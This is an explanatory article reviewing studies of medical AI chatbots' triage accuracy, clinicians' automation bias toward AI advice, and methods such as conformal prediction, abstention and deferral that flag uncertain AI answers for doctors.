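OpenEvidence is a chatbot for doctors that looks up medical literature before it answers. Jia, Omar and colleagues (2026) gave it the same 960 prompts in *OpenEvidence errs on the safe side in a structured test*. Two of the researchers had also worked on the ChatGPT Health test.

| | ChatGPT Health | OpenEvidence |
|---|---|---|
| Emergencies under-triaged | 51.6% | 12.5% |
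| – with test results | 56.2% | 0% |
| – with symptoms and history only | 46.9% | 25% |
| Home-care cases over-triaged | 64.8% | 68.0% |
| Correct, where only one level was acceptable | 66.2% | 71.3% |
| Responses with no triage level | 0 of 960 | 65 of 960 |

OpenEvidence missed far fewer emergencies than ChatGPT Health, and misleading comments had no measurable effect on its advice. But its 71.3% accuracy excludes 31 responses in which it declined to choose a level. Counting those as wrong lowers its accuracy to about 67%, almost the same as ChatGPT Health's. The two systems differed mainly in which mistakes they made, and for a patient with asthma that difference matters much more than average accuracy.

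The comparison can't show that searching the literature caused the improvement, because the systems also use different models and serve different users. It also has the same weakness as the first test, since its emergencies were the same two illnesses.

### What members of the public get from a chatbot

More than 40 million people a day consult ChatGPT about health, according to OpenAI figures in OPB's *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (2026). Most of them don't write like the doctors who prepare test cases. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Nature Medicine, February 2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical situations and asked what might be wrong and what kind of care to seek. They randomly assigned each person to use one of three models released in 2024 (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command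 R+) or whatever source the person would normally use, such as a search engine.

When given the descriptions directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right level of care in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in less than 44.2%. They did no better than the people without a chatbot.

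Most of the knowledge about conditions was therefore lost in the conversation. People left out symptoms or didn't pick out the right condition when the chatbot mentioned it among others. Wording also mattered. Two participants described a bleed around the brain in very similar terms, but one was told to seek emergency care and the other to rest in a dark room. The gap was much smaller for choosing the level of care, partly because the models did this poorly even with the full description.

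Newer models may ask better questions, so these percentages shouldn't be applied to today's chatbots. But testing a model on complete cases still can't show how well patients will do when they use it. UCSF CODEX's *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM* notes that doctors spend much of their training learning to diagnose from incomplete information.

### Good averages and missed emergencies

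Language models have also produced impressive results. In a 2026 study in *Science*, researchers gave OpenAI's o1 the records of emergency patients at three points in their care and asked for five possible diagnoses. *Did AI really beat ER doctors at ER triage?*, from You Can Know Things, explains that at the first two points o1's list was slightly more likely than those of two doctors to include the right diagnosis or something very close to it. By admission there was no difference. Both doctors were specialists in internal medicine, so the result doesn't show that o1 is better than emergency doctors. o1 also didn't have to decide who could safely wait, and a model that correctly diagnoses asthma could still wrongly send the patient home.

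A model's average accuracy also depends on the mix of cases. *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology* reports that six models triaged 89% of cases correctly, but half of all the cases were emergencies, which the models generally recognized. Sending every patient to the emergency department would have scored 50% without missing any emergencies. The same models could have scored lower on a set with more minor complaints.

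Rare failures hardly affect an average. ChatGPT Health's advice was acceptable in about 81% of all 960 responses, including those where two triage levels were acceptable. Correctly triaging all 33 missed emergencies would have raised that figure to only about 85%. The effect would be even smaller among ordinary users, because emergencies probably make up a smaller share of their questions.

The newer models that Xiao and colleagues tested show the same gap. ChatGPT-5.5 gave clinically acceptable first answers to 88% of all questions, but under-triaged 8% of the high-risk ones. The figures were 81% and 16% for Gemini 3.5 Flash, and 74% and 22% for Grok 4.1. A third of the questions were high-risk by design, so these averages don't describe ordinary use either.

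Asking again exposes some of these errors but not others. If a model gives three different dates for one person's birthday, the user can see that its answers are unreliable. But ChatGPT Health gave the asthma patient the same advice, which wasn't urgent enough, in 28 of 32 responses, so someone who asked twice would probably have received the wrong advice both times.

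## How clinicians come to accept wrong advice

A wrong answer from an AI system harms a patient only if somebody acts on it, and hospitals count on doctors to prevent that. In experiments, doctors reject some wrong advice but accept a lot of it. This tendency, called automation bias, affects experienced radiologists as well as beginners, and even doctors with training in AI. Doctors also sometimes ignore correct advice.

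### False marks and missing marks

Automation bias can lead a doctor to follow wrong advice, which researchers call an error of commission. It can also lead her to miss something because the system didn't flag it, which they call an error of omission.

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* describes an experiment on errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice. Nine readers examined 20 brain scans for aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery, both with and without an AI tool. On scans where the tool had marked something harmless, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the marks and in 7 of 30 with them. Moderately experienced readers did so in 18 without the marks and 14 with them, and very experienced readers in 19 both ways. The same people read the same scans both ways, so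 difficult scans can't explain the drop. But the groups were tiny, so the experiment is stronger evidence that false marks mislead people than that long experience protects them.

Clinicians may also make errors of omission, missing a problem because the AI did not flag it. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, describes an eye-tracking study in which ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service read 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. On the cancers that the AI missed, their median sensitivity was 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. With the prompts, they also looked at these cancers less often and for less time, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, so the missing prompt seems to have changed where they looked, and not only how they judged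 what they saw. The study was small, and its organizers deliberately chose a set of images with many AI errors.

Omissions may be harder to prevent. A reader who doubts one of the tool's marks can re-examine that spot, but to catch something the tool failed to mark, she has to search the whole image as carefully as if she had no tool.

### Why doctors accept advice

One proposed cause is the authority people attribute to computers. *Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021) tested this with 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine. Each diagnosed eight chest X-rays using written advice. Human experts produced all the advice, but the researchers told some participants it came from an AI system and others that it came from an experienced radiologist. Each participant got wrong advice on two randomly chosen X-rays.

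Wrong advice sharply lowered accuracy in both groups, and its supposed source made no significant difference. Radiologists rated the advice as poorer when they thought it came from AI, but it still misled them. A doctor's stated distrust of AI may therefore be a poor guide to whether she follows its advice. The result also suggests that much of automation bias is a general readiness to accept advice from any source.

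Gaube and colleagues also concluded that some doctors are especially susceptible. About 28% of radiologists misdiagnosed both X-rays that came with wrong advice, and another 28% resisted the advice both times. But two X-rays are too few to identify a susceptible doctor. If every radiologist had the same 50% chance of resisting each piece of wrong advice, 25% would misdiagnose both X-rays and 25% would resist both times by chance.

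Workload is another likely cause. AHRQ, the US government agency for research on healthcare quality, reports that automation bias is a particular risk under time pressure. It also points out that doctors who use AI to save time may do so by reviewing its output less carefully.

Checking can take a lot of effort for each error it prevents. Suppose a thorough check takes three minutes and the AI is wrong once in 50 cases. A doctor who checks everything spends 150 minutes for each AI error, and if she recognizes only half of them, 300 minutes for each error she corrects. That may be well worth it if the error is a missed cancer. But she notices the effort of every check, while only one in 100 leads her to correct an error.

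The effort of checking advice also depends on its form. Sánchez suggests that a mark on a mammogram is easy to check because the reader can inspect the spot, whereas checking a written diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as reaching one independently. This is still a hypothesis, but it would help explain why doctors find a language model's errors hard to catch.

A record of correct answers makes checking seem even less worthwhile. People monitor reliable systems poorly, a tendency AHRQ calls automation complacency. Relying more on a system that has usually been right is sensible up to a point, but a short run of successes is weak evidence. A system that errs in 20% of cases has an 11% chance of getting ten in a row right. A record built on ordinary cases is also a poor guide to unusual ones, such as the asthma attack that ChatGPT Health misjudged although it handled strokes correctly.

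### Twelve wrong suggestions in mammography

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and rate each on BI-RADS, the standard scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI system but actually chosen by the researchers. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to win the radiologists' confidence. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

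| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists gave the wrong rating more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists were especially likely to follow a suggestion that overstated how suspicious a mammogram was, an error that can lead to an unnecessary biopsy.

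The gap of 60 percentage points among inexperienced readers doesn't measure the harm done by the wrong suggestions. Every mammogram had a suggestion, so nobody knows how these radiologists would have rated the same images alone, and the 12 images with wrong suggestions may have been harder than the rest. Gaube's experiment avoided this problem by assigning wrong advice to X-rays at random. Sánchez adds that 12 errors in 40 is far above the error rate of systems in clinical use, and that the readings had no consequences for patients.

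The radiologists chose a different rating about a fifth of the time even when the suggestion was right, so they were not simply copying the suggestions.

### How accurate the AI must be to help

Whether a doctor does better with AI depends on how often the AI is right and on how she responds in each case. Let p be the share of cases in which the AI is right. Let a be her accuracy when it is right and b her accuracy when it is wrong. Then:

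Assisted accuracy = pa + (1 − p)b

Suppose a doctor working alone is right in 80% of cases. With AI, she is right in 92% of the cases where the AI is right and 45% of those where it is wrong. If p is the share of cases the AI gets right, her accuracy with it is 0.92p + 0.45(1 − p). The AI helps her if this is greater than 0.80, which requires p to be above (0.80 − 0.45) / (0.92 − 0.45), or about 74%.

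| AI alone | Doctor alone | Doctor with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 80% | 73.2% |
| 70% | 80% | 77.9% |
| 80% | 80% | 82.6% |
| 90% | 80% | 87.3% |
| 95% | 80% | 89.7% |

An AI that is less accurate than the doctor can still help her, as it does here when it is right between 74% and 80% of the time. Once it is right more than about 85% of the time, it does better alone than she does with it. At 90%, it is wrong in 100 of every 1,000 cases, and she corrects 45 of these errors. But she also overrules it in 72 of the 900 cases where it is right, so her changes produce 27 more errors than they remove.

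This doesn't settle whether she should make the final decision, because accuracy counts all errors equally. If the 45 corrections are cancers that the AI missed and the 72 mistakes are unneeded follow-up scans, the patients are probably better off with her involved.

It is therefore better to do the calculation separately for sick and healthy patients. Suppose 100 women have breast cancer and the AI flags 90 of them. Without the AI, readers find 72 of those 90 cancers and 7 of the 10 the AI misses, for a total of 79. With it, they find 83 of the 90 but only 4 of the 10, much as in the eye-tracking study, for a total of 87. The AI has caused readers to miss three cancers and helped them find 11 others, so a study of only the AI's errors would show only the harm.

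The values of a and b are not fixed. If a better AI makes the doctor less vigilant, b will fall. Suppose p rises from 80% to 95% while b drops from 45% to 20%. Her overall accuracy still improves, from 82.6% to 88.4%. She now misses 80% of the AI's errors instead of 55%, but the AI makes fewer errors, so the number she misses in 1,000 cases falls from 110 to 40. Results can therefore improve even as the doctor becomes complacent, but she is then a much weaker safeguard if the AI suddenly gets worse, for example because of dataset shift.

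### Explanations of a biased model

An obvious way to raise b is to show doctors why the system reached its answer. In *AI Bias May Impair Accuracy*, published by the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), Dratsch suggests that teaching users about a system's reasoning could reduce automation bias. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested whether explanations help when a model is deliberately biased.

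Their participants were clinicians at hospitals in 13 American states. According to AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*, the survey ran from April 2022 to January 2023 and had nine vignettes, or short written cases, about hospitalized patients. Jabbour and colleagues report that the clinicians saw AI models' predictions for six of the cases. The researchers randomly chose which clinicians would also see an explanation, which was an image showing the parts of an X-ray that had influenced the model.

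Diagnostic accuracy was 4.4 percentage points higher with a standard model's predictions and explanations than without AI. It was 11.3 points lower with predictions from the biased models, and Jabbour and colleagues found that explanations did not undo this loss. Some of the explanations should have aroused suspicion because, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, they highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80.

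One possible reason is that such an explanation shows which parts of the input the model used, but not what is wrong with the patient. A clinician who sees that the model relied on bone density still has to make the diagnosis herself, and the model's answer could be right by luck.

These figures suggest that if a model behaved like the standard one for most patients and like the biased ones for the rest, its average benefit would disappear once the rest made up about 28% of patients (4.4 / (4.4 + 11.3)). Below that share, average diagnostic accuracy would still improve, but the patients affected by the bias would get worse diagnoses. A hospital that checked only overall accuracy could miss a bias that affected only, for instance, patients over 80.

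Explaining a model's predictions may add little to clinicians' accuracy, even when the model is good. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% without AI, 87.7% with its predictions and 88.5% when they also saw explanations, but the gain from adding explanations was not statistically significant. Sánchez warns that a persuasive explanation might increase trust in wrong answers, because methods that explain a prediction afterwards only approximate what the model did.

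In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025) showed radiographers and students heat maps and diagnoses from a model that was right on only 12 of 21 X-ray examinations. The participants trusted the model less by the end, even though they never learned the correct answers. But the feedback did not improve their accuracy when the model was wrong.

### Doctors trained to question AI

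Doctors may accept a language model's errors even when they know its weaknesses. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial that Qazi and colleagues ran in Pakistan from June to August 2025. All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically.

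The physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half of the physicians got the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers had put errors into the recommendations for three of the cases. Three doctors graded the answers without knowing which group each physician was in. They gave credit for the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, and the proposed next steps.

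Physicians with unaltered recommendations averaged 84.9%, and those with flawed ones averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The flawed recommendations also reduced how often physicians' first-choice diagnosis was right, from 90.5% to 76.1% of cases.

These averages cover all six cases, but only three contained errors. If the groups did equally well on the other three, the errors lowered scores by about 28 points in the cases they affected. Some physicians may not have seen the errors, since NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT.

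Everyone in the trial had the training, so the trial can't show whether it helped. There was also no group without AI, so the trial doesn't show how much worse flawed advice is than no advice. It does show that 20 hours of training is not enough to protect doctors fully from flawed advice. Some of the same researchers have since tested a behavioural nudge as a further safeguard.

### When outcomes contradict the AI

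The doctors in these experiments never found out whether the advice was right. In practice, doctors often see how their patients fare, which should let them discover a system's errors. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested whether they do.

In the first experiment, 105 physicians treated 60 imaginary patients with a fictitious disease. An AI system had supposedly classified 30 of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and 30 as having low sensitivity. For each patient, the physician saw the label, decided whether to give the drug and immediately learned whether the patient recovered. The labels were meaningless, because in each group 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it.

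The physicians gave the drug to 89% of the patients with the "high" label and 56% of those with the "low" label. At the end they rated its effectiveness from 0 to 100. The drug raised the recovery rate by 50 percentage points in both groups, so the right answer was 50, but their average ratings were 69.5 for the "high" group and 51 for the "low" group.

The physicians' own decisions helped hide the error. The table shows what the average physician would have seen, given these treatment rates and the programmed recovery rates.

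| Label | Treated | Treated and recovered | Untreated | Untreated and recovered | All recoveries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High sensitivity | 26.8 | 18.8 | 3.2 | 0.6 | 19.4 of 30 (65%) |
| Low sensitivity | 16.7 | 11.7 | 13.3 | 2.7 | 14.4 of 30 (48%) |

Patients with the "high" label recovered more often, but only because more of them got the drug. A physician who counted recoveries under each label would conclude that the AI was right. To discover the error, she would have to compare only the treated patients, who recovered at the same 70% rate under both labels. Her mistake would also harm patients, because 14 patients with the "low" label recovered, when about 21 would have if all of them had been treated.

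The second experiment, with 118 other physicians, used an ineffective drug. In both groups, 70% of patients recovered whether they took it or not. The physicians gave it to 78% of patients with the "high" label and 37% of those with the "low" label, and rated its effectiveness at 67.6 and 47.2, although the correct rating was zero for both.

Only untreated patients could show that people recovered equally well without the drug, but on average a physician left fewer than 7 of the 30 patients with the "high" label untreated. A physician who treated all 30 would have seen about 21 recover and had no untreated patients with that label for comparison. Physicians who gave more of the drug also tended to rate it as more effective. A randomized trial avoids this problem by leaving some patients in each group untreated, whatever the doctor expects.

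Selective treatment is only part of the explanation. The average physician left 19 patients with the "low" label untreated and saw about 13 of them recover, which should have raised doubts about the drug. The ratings of nearly 70 for the other patients are close to the recovery rate among treated patients, so some physicians may have judged the drug by that rate alone.

Vinas and colleagues accept that following the label may have been reasonable for doctors who knew nothing about the disease and had no reason to think the AI was untested. That could excuse their early decisions, but it is a weaker excuse for rating a worthless drug as effective after 60 patients. The participants were volunteers from an online survey platform who said they were doctors, and they had none of the other information they would have about a real patient.

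The experiments also had no group with labels from another source, so they can't show that AI was the cause. The researchers had earlier found the same pattern among members of the public. In the first experiment, doctors' attitudes to AI and their opinion of this system's reliability had no significant effect on how often they gave the drug. As in Gaube's study, the advice seems to have mattered more than the doctors' opinion of its source.

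### Correct advice that doctors ignore

A doctor who ignores AI avoids automation bias but gains nothing from the tool. In the invented example, if the AI were right 95% of the time, she would be right 80% of the time without it and close to 90% of the time using it as she normally does.

*What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* (Hildt, 2025) describes a similar case in Denmark, where developers built a model that monitors emergency calls and alerts the dispatcher to a possible cardiac arrest. On recorded calls, it recognized more cardiac arrests than dispatchers did, and did so faster. But in a randomized trial with live calls, dispatchers who received its alerts did not identify significantly more cardiac arrests than those who didn't.

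The dispatchers seem to have neglected the alerts, though nobody has studied why. Hildt suggests that they may have had too little training with the system or too little trust in it, since it gave no reasons for its alerts. Their caution may also have been partly justified, because the model's alarms were right less often than the dispatchers' own, and each false alarm could send an ambulance to someone who didn't need it.

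Radiologists can also underuse AI. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Agarwal and colleagues found that radiologists gave AI predictions too little weight compared with their own judgement.

The same problem may affect doctors who use language models. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Goh, Gallo and colleagues gave some physicians access to GPT-4 for difficult written cases. Sánchez reports that these physicians had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those without it, and that GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The physicians may have dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression. They may also have written poor prompts, and the trial didn't test either explanation.

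Making doctors more sceptical of AI can lead them to reject more wrong advice but also more correct advice. Suppose a warning to distrust the AI raises the invented doctor's accuracy when the AI is wrong (b) from 45% to 60%, but lowers her accuracy when it is right (a) from 92% to 88%. Her overall accuracy rises from 73% to 77% if the AI is right 60% of the time, but falls from 87% to 85% if the AI is right 90% of the time. The aim is appropriate reliance, which means accepting correct advice and rejecting wrong advice, so a hospital needs to measure both a and b before it tells staff to trust a system more or less.

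### Written cases and real clinics

Most of these experiments used written cases or selected images, and researchers chose how often the advice was wrong. The advice was wrong for 2 of 8 X-rays in Gaube's study, for 12 of the last 40 mammograms in Dratsch's and for 3 of 6 cases in Qazi's. These rates let researchers study errors with few participants, but the results can't show how often wrong advice misleads doctors in practice.

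Experiments may overstate or understate the problem. A radiologist in a clinic may be more careful because a real patient could suffer, and she can compare earlier images, order another scan or ask a colleague. But she may also be tired and in a hurry, and she has less reason to stay alert if the AI errs once a month rather than in every third case, as it might in an experiment.

Accuracy on a set of cases may also be too narrow a measure. Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025) argue in *Over-Relying on Reliance* that evaluations based on trust, reliance and performance on the AI's own task often fail to show when a system is useful to clinicians. For example, a doctor might reject a suggested diagnosis but order a helpful test because of it, and a count of accepted suggestions would record only the rejection.

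*Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* reports an experiment much closer to real work than a written case. Physicians assessed six simulated patients with sepsis in a mock intensive care unit, where they examined a mannequin and reviewed the patient's data. An experimenter playing the nurse then asked them to prescribe fluids and blood pressure drugs for the next hour. An AI gave them recommendations, some of which were unsafe. But the experiment can't show how the same physicians would treat the AI's advice after a year in which it had nearly always been right.

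## Uncertainty signals and models that decline to answer

Doctors who can't check every AI answer thoroughly would benefit from knowing which ones are most likely to be wrong. Developers have tried to make AI systems report uncertainty or pass uncertain cases to a person. Either approach helps only if the uncertainty signal appears when the system is about to make a mistake.

### Four measures of doubt

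A developer can correct a model's probabilities by comparing them with earlier patients' outcomes. Suppose a model gave its chosen diagnosis a probability of 90% in 200 past cases and was right in 140. Recalibration would replace 90% with 70% in future cases. The new figure reflects both the aleatoric uncertainty among patients with that score and the model's usual rate of error. But it is an average over those patients, so it can't show that one of them has a disease missing from the training data.

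Comparing several models captures part of the epistemic uncertainty. Wide disagreement shows that a patient's estimate depends on the choice of model. Agreement is harder to interpret, because models trained on similar data may make the same mistake. Models can also agree when the diagnosis is very uncertain, as when five models all give a risk of 50%.

Software can ask a language model the same question many times and count how often each answer comes back. If the diagnosis keeps changing, the model was probably guessing. Either kind of uncertainty can cause the changes, and the count doesn't distinguish between them. It also misses any error the model repeats, such as ChatGPT Health's advice about the asthma attack.

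A user can ask a language model how confident it is, but the reply is also generated text, and nothing guarantees that 90% of the answers given with 90% confidence are right. The Brighter Side's *MIT researchers look to create a more ‘humble’ AI* cites benchmarking work in which even accurate models expressed almost the same confidence in wrong answers as in right ones. Recalibration can't fix that. If a model states 90% every time and is right in 75% of cases, changing the figure to 75% makes it correct on average, but a doctor still can't use it to decide which answers to check.

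A model's stated confidence can also fail to reflect uncertainty about whether the model applies to a particular patient. In Managed Healthcare Executive's *Overcoming the overconfidence problem* (2026), Maximin Lange of King's College London describes models that gave the same confidence score to a textbook case and to a patient unlike any in their training data.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction returns a set of possible diagnoses instead of one. *ConfAgents* (2025) describes the standard version, split conformal prediction, which works with any model that gives probabilities. The method needs calibration cases, which are patients with known diagnoses whose data the developers did not use in training.

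Suppose a hospital has 99 calibration cases and wants its sets to omit the true diagnosis no more than 10% of the time. It proceeds as follows:

1. Score each case as one minus the probability the model gave to the true diagnosis. A patient with pneumonia to whom the model gave a 70% probability of pneumonia scores 0.30.
2. Sort the 99 scores and take the 90th smallest as the threshold. Suppose it is 0.85.
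3. For a new patient, calculate one minus the probability of each possible diagnosis, and keep every diagnosis whose score does not exceed 0.85. In practice this means keeping every diagnosis with a probability of at least 15%.

If the model gives a woman an 88% probability of pneumonia, 9% of heart failure and 3% of a clot in the lung, her set of diagnoses contains only pneumonia. If it gives a man 48%, 32% and 20% for the same conditions, his set contains all three.

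The 90th score is the right one because the new patient makes 100. If he comes from the same population as the calibration cases, the score of his true diagnosis is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the order. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case the set includes his true diagnosis. For n calibration cases and an error target α, the general rule is:

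Position of the threshold = (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up

Here that is 100 × 0.9 = 90. The argument holds even if the model is inaccurate or poorly calibrated. A poor model gives low probabilities to many true diagnoses, which raises the threshold and makes the sets larger. According to *Conformal Risk Prediction for Non-Alcoholic Fatty Liver Disease Using Gradient Boosting* (2026), the only assumption is exchangeability, meaning that the calibration cases and the new patient were equally likely to arrive in any order.

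### What the 90% guarantee leaves out

*Conformal Prediction and Trustworthy AI* (2025) gives the example of a set containing diseases B and D at a 95% confidence level, which it explains as a 95% probability that the patient has one of the two. The figure is the method's success rate over many patients, but a doctor could easily take it as a statement about the patient in front of her. Suppose a patient must have one of the three diagnoses a model considers. A set of all three is certain to be right, so if the method is right 90% of the time overall, the smaller sets must be right less than 90% of the time.

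A prediction set that contains all three diagnostic categories is useless because it rules nothing out. *Uncertainty aware prediction from incomplete clinical records* (2026), which tested prediction sets on Parkinsonian disorders, therefore reports how often the sets contained every category as well as how often they included the recorded diagnosis. It also compares the sets across 21 combinations of models and missing data, and notes that sets can be identical across combinations and still omit the right diagnosis.

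The guarantee doesn't hold separately for each subgroup either. Imagine 1,000 patients, 900 with common conditions and 100 with rare ones. If the sets include the true diagnosis for 846 of the first group (94%) and 54 of the second (54%), the overall rate is still 90%. Calculating a separate threshold for each group can correct this if the hospital knows which group a patient belongs to and has enough calibration cases from that group.

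There are often too few cases to show that a model rarely makes serious errors. To show with 95% confidence that an error rate is below 1%, a hospital needs about 300 cases without a single error. *Certify, Report, or Refuse* (2026) presents a method that tests whether the evidence supports such a claim. The method could certify a 5% limit on severe errors for COVID-19 images and for skin images overall, but not for squamous cell carcinoma, a skin cancer. It could not certify a 1% limit in any of its three imaging tasks, because the researchers had too few severe cases to do so even if the model had made no errors.

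The 90% is also an average over the sets of calibration cases a hospital might draw. With 99 cases, the real rate can vary by chance between about 83% and 95%, and with 999 cases it should be between 88% and 92%. *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (2025) warns that the usual guarantee, which holds for a calibration group of any size, may encourage inexperienced clinicians to rely on groups that are too small.

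Dataset shift breaks the guarantee. If a new scanner makes the model less certain of true diagnoses, so that 25% of their scores exceed the old threshold, the sets will omit the true diagnosis in 25% of cases. To detect this, staff would have to check the sets against confirmed diagnoses from the new scanner.

When the conditions hold, the sets can be informative. *Probing, Fusion, and Trustworthiness* (2026) applied the method to cancer types and found that the set still contained the correct label in 79.7% of the cases that the model misclassified. For one breast cancer patient, the set included "indeterminate" and two labels that differed in the level of HER2, a protein that affects the choice of drugs. The set therefore pointed to a laboratory test that doctors should do before choosing a treatment.

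The 79.7% is less impressive than it sounds, because larger sets automatically include more of the answers a model got wrong. *Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification* compared such sets with the labels several experts gave the same images. The sets reliably included the true class but often added unlikely ones. A doctor who receives many sets like that may stop reading them carefully.

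### Declining to answer

A model that can abstain answers only when its confidence reaches a set threshold and otherwise leaves the case to a doctor. Raising the threshold lowers the model's error rate but also its coverage, the share of cases it answers. The table illustrates this trade-off with invented numbers for 1,000 cases.

| Confidence needed to answer | Coverage | Model's errors | Model's error rate | Doctor's errors on the rest | Total errors |
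|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100 | 10% | 0 | 100 |
| 70% | 80% | 40 | 5% | 40 | 80 |
| 90% | 50% | 10 | 2% | 75 | 85 |
| 98% | 20% | 2 | 1% | 96 | 98 |

The strictest rule gives the model an error rate of only 1%, but it leaves 800 cases to the doctor and prevents almost no errors in total. A cut-off of 70% works best. On the 200 cases below it, the doctor makes 40 errors, while the model would have made 60. On the 300 cases between 70% and 90%, the doctor makes 35 errors and the model would have made 30, so referring those cases adds five errors. A developer can't find the best cut-off from the model's uncertainty alone, because it also depends on how well the doctor does on the same cases.

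No cut-off in the table removes the model's most confident errors. Two remain even at 98%, and no doctor sees them.

Referring selected cases to people can save a lot of work when mistakes are easy to correct. *Confidence-linked and uncertainty-based staged framework for phenotype validation using large language models* (2025) used language models to check whether patient records showed a condition, with people reviewing selected records. It reports 75% less manual review. The F1 score, which combines sensitivity and positive predictive value, rose from 0.840 to 0.955 over three stages. Emergency care is different because patients can't wait for a mistake to be corrected.

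### Learning when to defer

A system can learn from past cases whether to rely on the model or the doctor. *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral to clinicians* (Dvijotham et al., 2023) describes an early medical example called CoDoC. CoDoC compares the model's confidence scores and the doctors' opinions with the true diagnoses in past cases to find the range of scores in which the doctors were right more often than the model. It then sends new cases in that range to doctors. In a test on past mammograms from Britain, it gave 25% fewer false positives than two human readers with arbitration, missed no more cancers and reduced the clinicians' workload by 66%.

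*CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist* later applied the idea to scarring of the liver. Radiologists were better at diagnosing cirrhosis, the most advanced stage, and the model was better at detecting early scarring, so dividing the cases between them could improve on either alone. The combined system reduced the need for radiologists' assessments by between 73.7% and 92.0%. Its Obuchowski index, a version of the AUROC for more than two stages, was 0.92 on the internal test set and 0.87 and 0.86 on two external ones. Its performance was comparable to that of transient elastography, a scan that measures how stiff the liver is.

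This kind of deferral also avoids one cause of automation bias, since a doctor can read a deferred case without seeing the model's answer. But the system learns when to defer from the past decisions of particular doctors. If a hospital with less experienced radiologists adopts the system, it may send them cases the model would have handled better.

*Third annual transplant AI symposium* describes work by Pranav Rajpurkar in which the confidence of both the radiologist and the AI determines when to show the AI's result. In a randomized study of 227 radiologists, errors fell by 10 percentage points in cases where the radiologist was uncertain and the AI was confident.

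Deferral with language models is at an earlier stage. The China National Center for Cardiovascular Diseases has registered a randomized trial, *Scalable Clinical Oversight of Large Language Models Via Uncertainty Triangulation*, of a system that refers doubtful diagnoses to clinicians. The system identifies them using disagreement among models, inconsistency between repeated answers and a critique of the model's reasoning. The trial will test whether this saves physicians time without making them less accurate at classifying coronary heart disease. It had not begun recruiting in May 2026.

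### A traffic light for ChatGPT's advice

An uncertainty signal can also help doctors see which recommendations to check more closely, while leaving every decision to them. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested such a signal in the preprint *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a follow-up to the trial in which flawed advice from ChatGPT-4o misled AI-trained physicians. In the new study, 72 AI-trained physicians assessed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had planted serious errors in three of the recommendations.

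When a randomly chosen group of physicians opened a recommendation, they also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, as a reminder that it makes mistakes, and a rating of that particular recommendation, shown as a number and a traffic light. According to the trial's registration by Lahore University of Management Sciences, three models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) would each rate their confidence in the recommendation. The light would be red if the average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was above that but below 100%, and green if it was 100%. Even a green light would come with a standard warning about AI.

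Physicians who saw the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning than those who saw only the recommendations (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The true effect could be large or hardly noticeable. The overall score doesn't show whether the physicians rejected more of the bad advice, made better use of the good advice, or both. If the whole gain came from the three flawed cases, it would be about 15 points in those cases. The two cues always appeared together, so the trial can't isolate the traffic light's effect.

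### When the models share an error

A panel of models is a much better check if its members make different mistakes. If three models each miss 20% of errors independently, all three together miss only 0.8% (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2), but if they always miss the same errors, the panel catches no more than a single model would.

In the nudge trial, GPT-5.1 both produced the recommendations and served on the panel that rated them, so the panel was not fully independent. However, the researchers wrote the errors themselves, which probably made them easier for the panel to detect. A model may well rate its own mistake as correct, and models from other companies may make the same mistake. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2 made the same mistake in most of their multiple-choice answers to Fraile Navarro's asthma case, so comparing the two would have given little warning.

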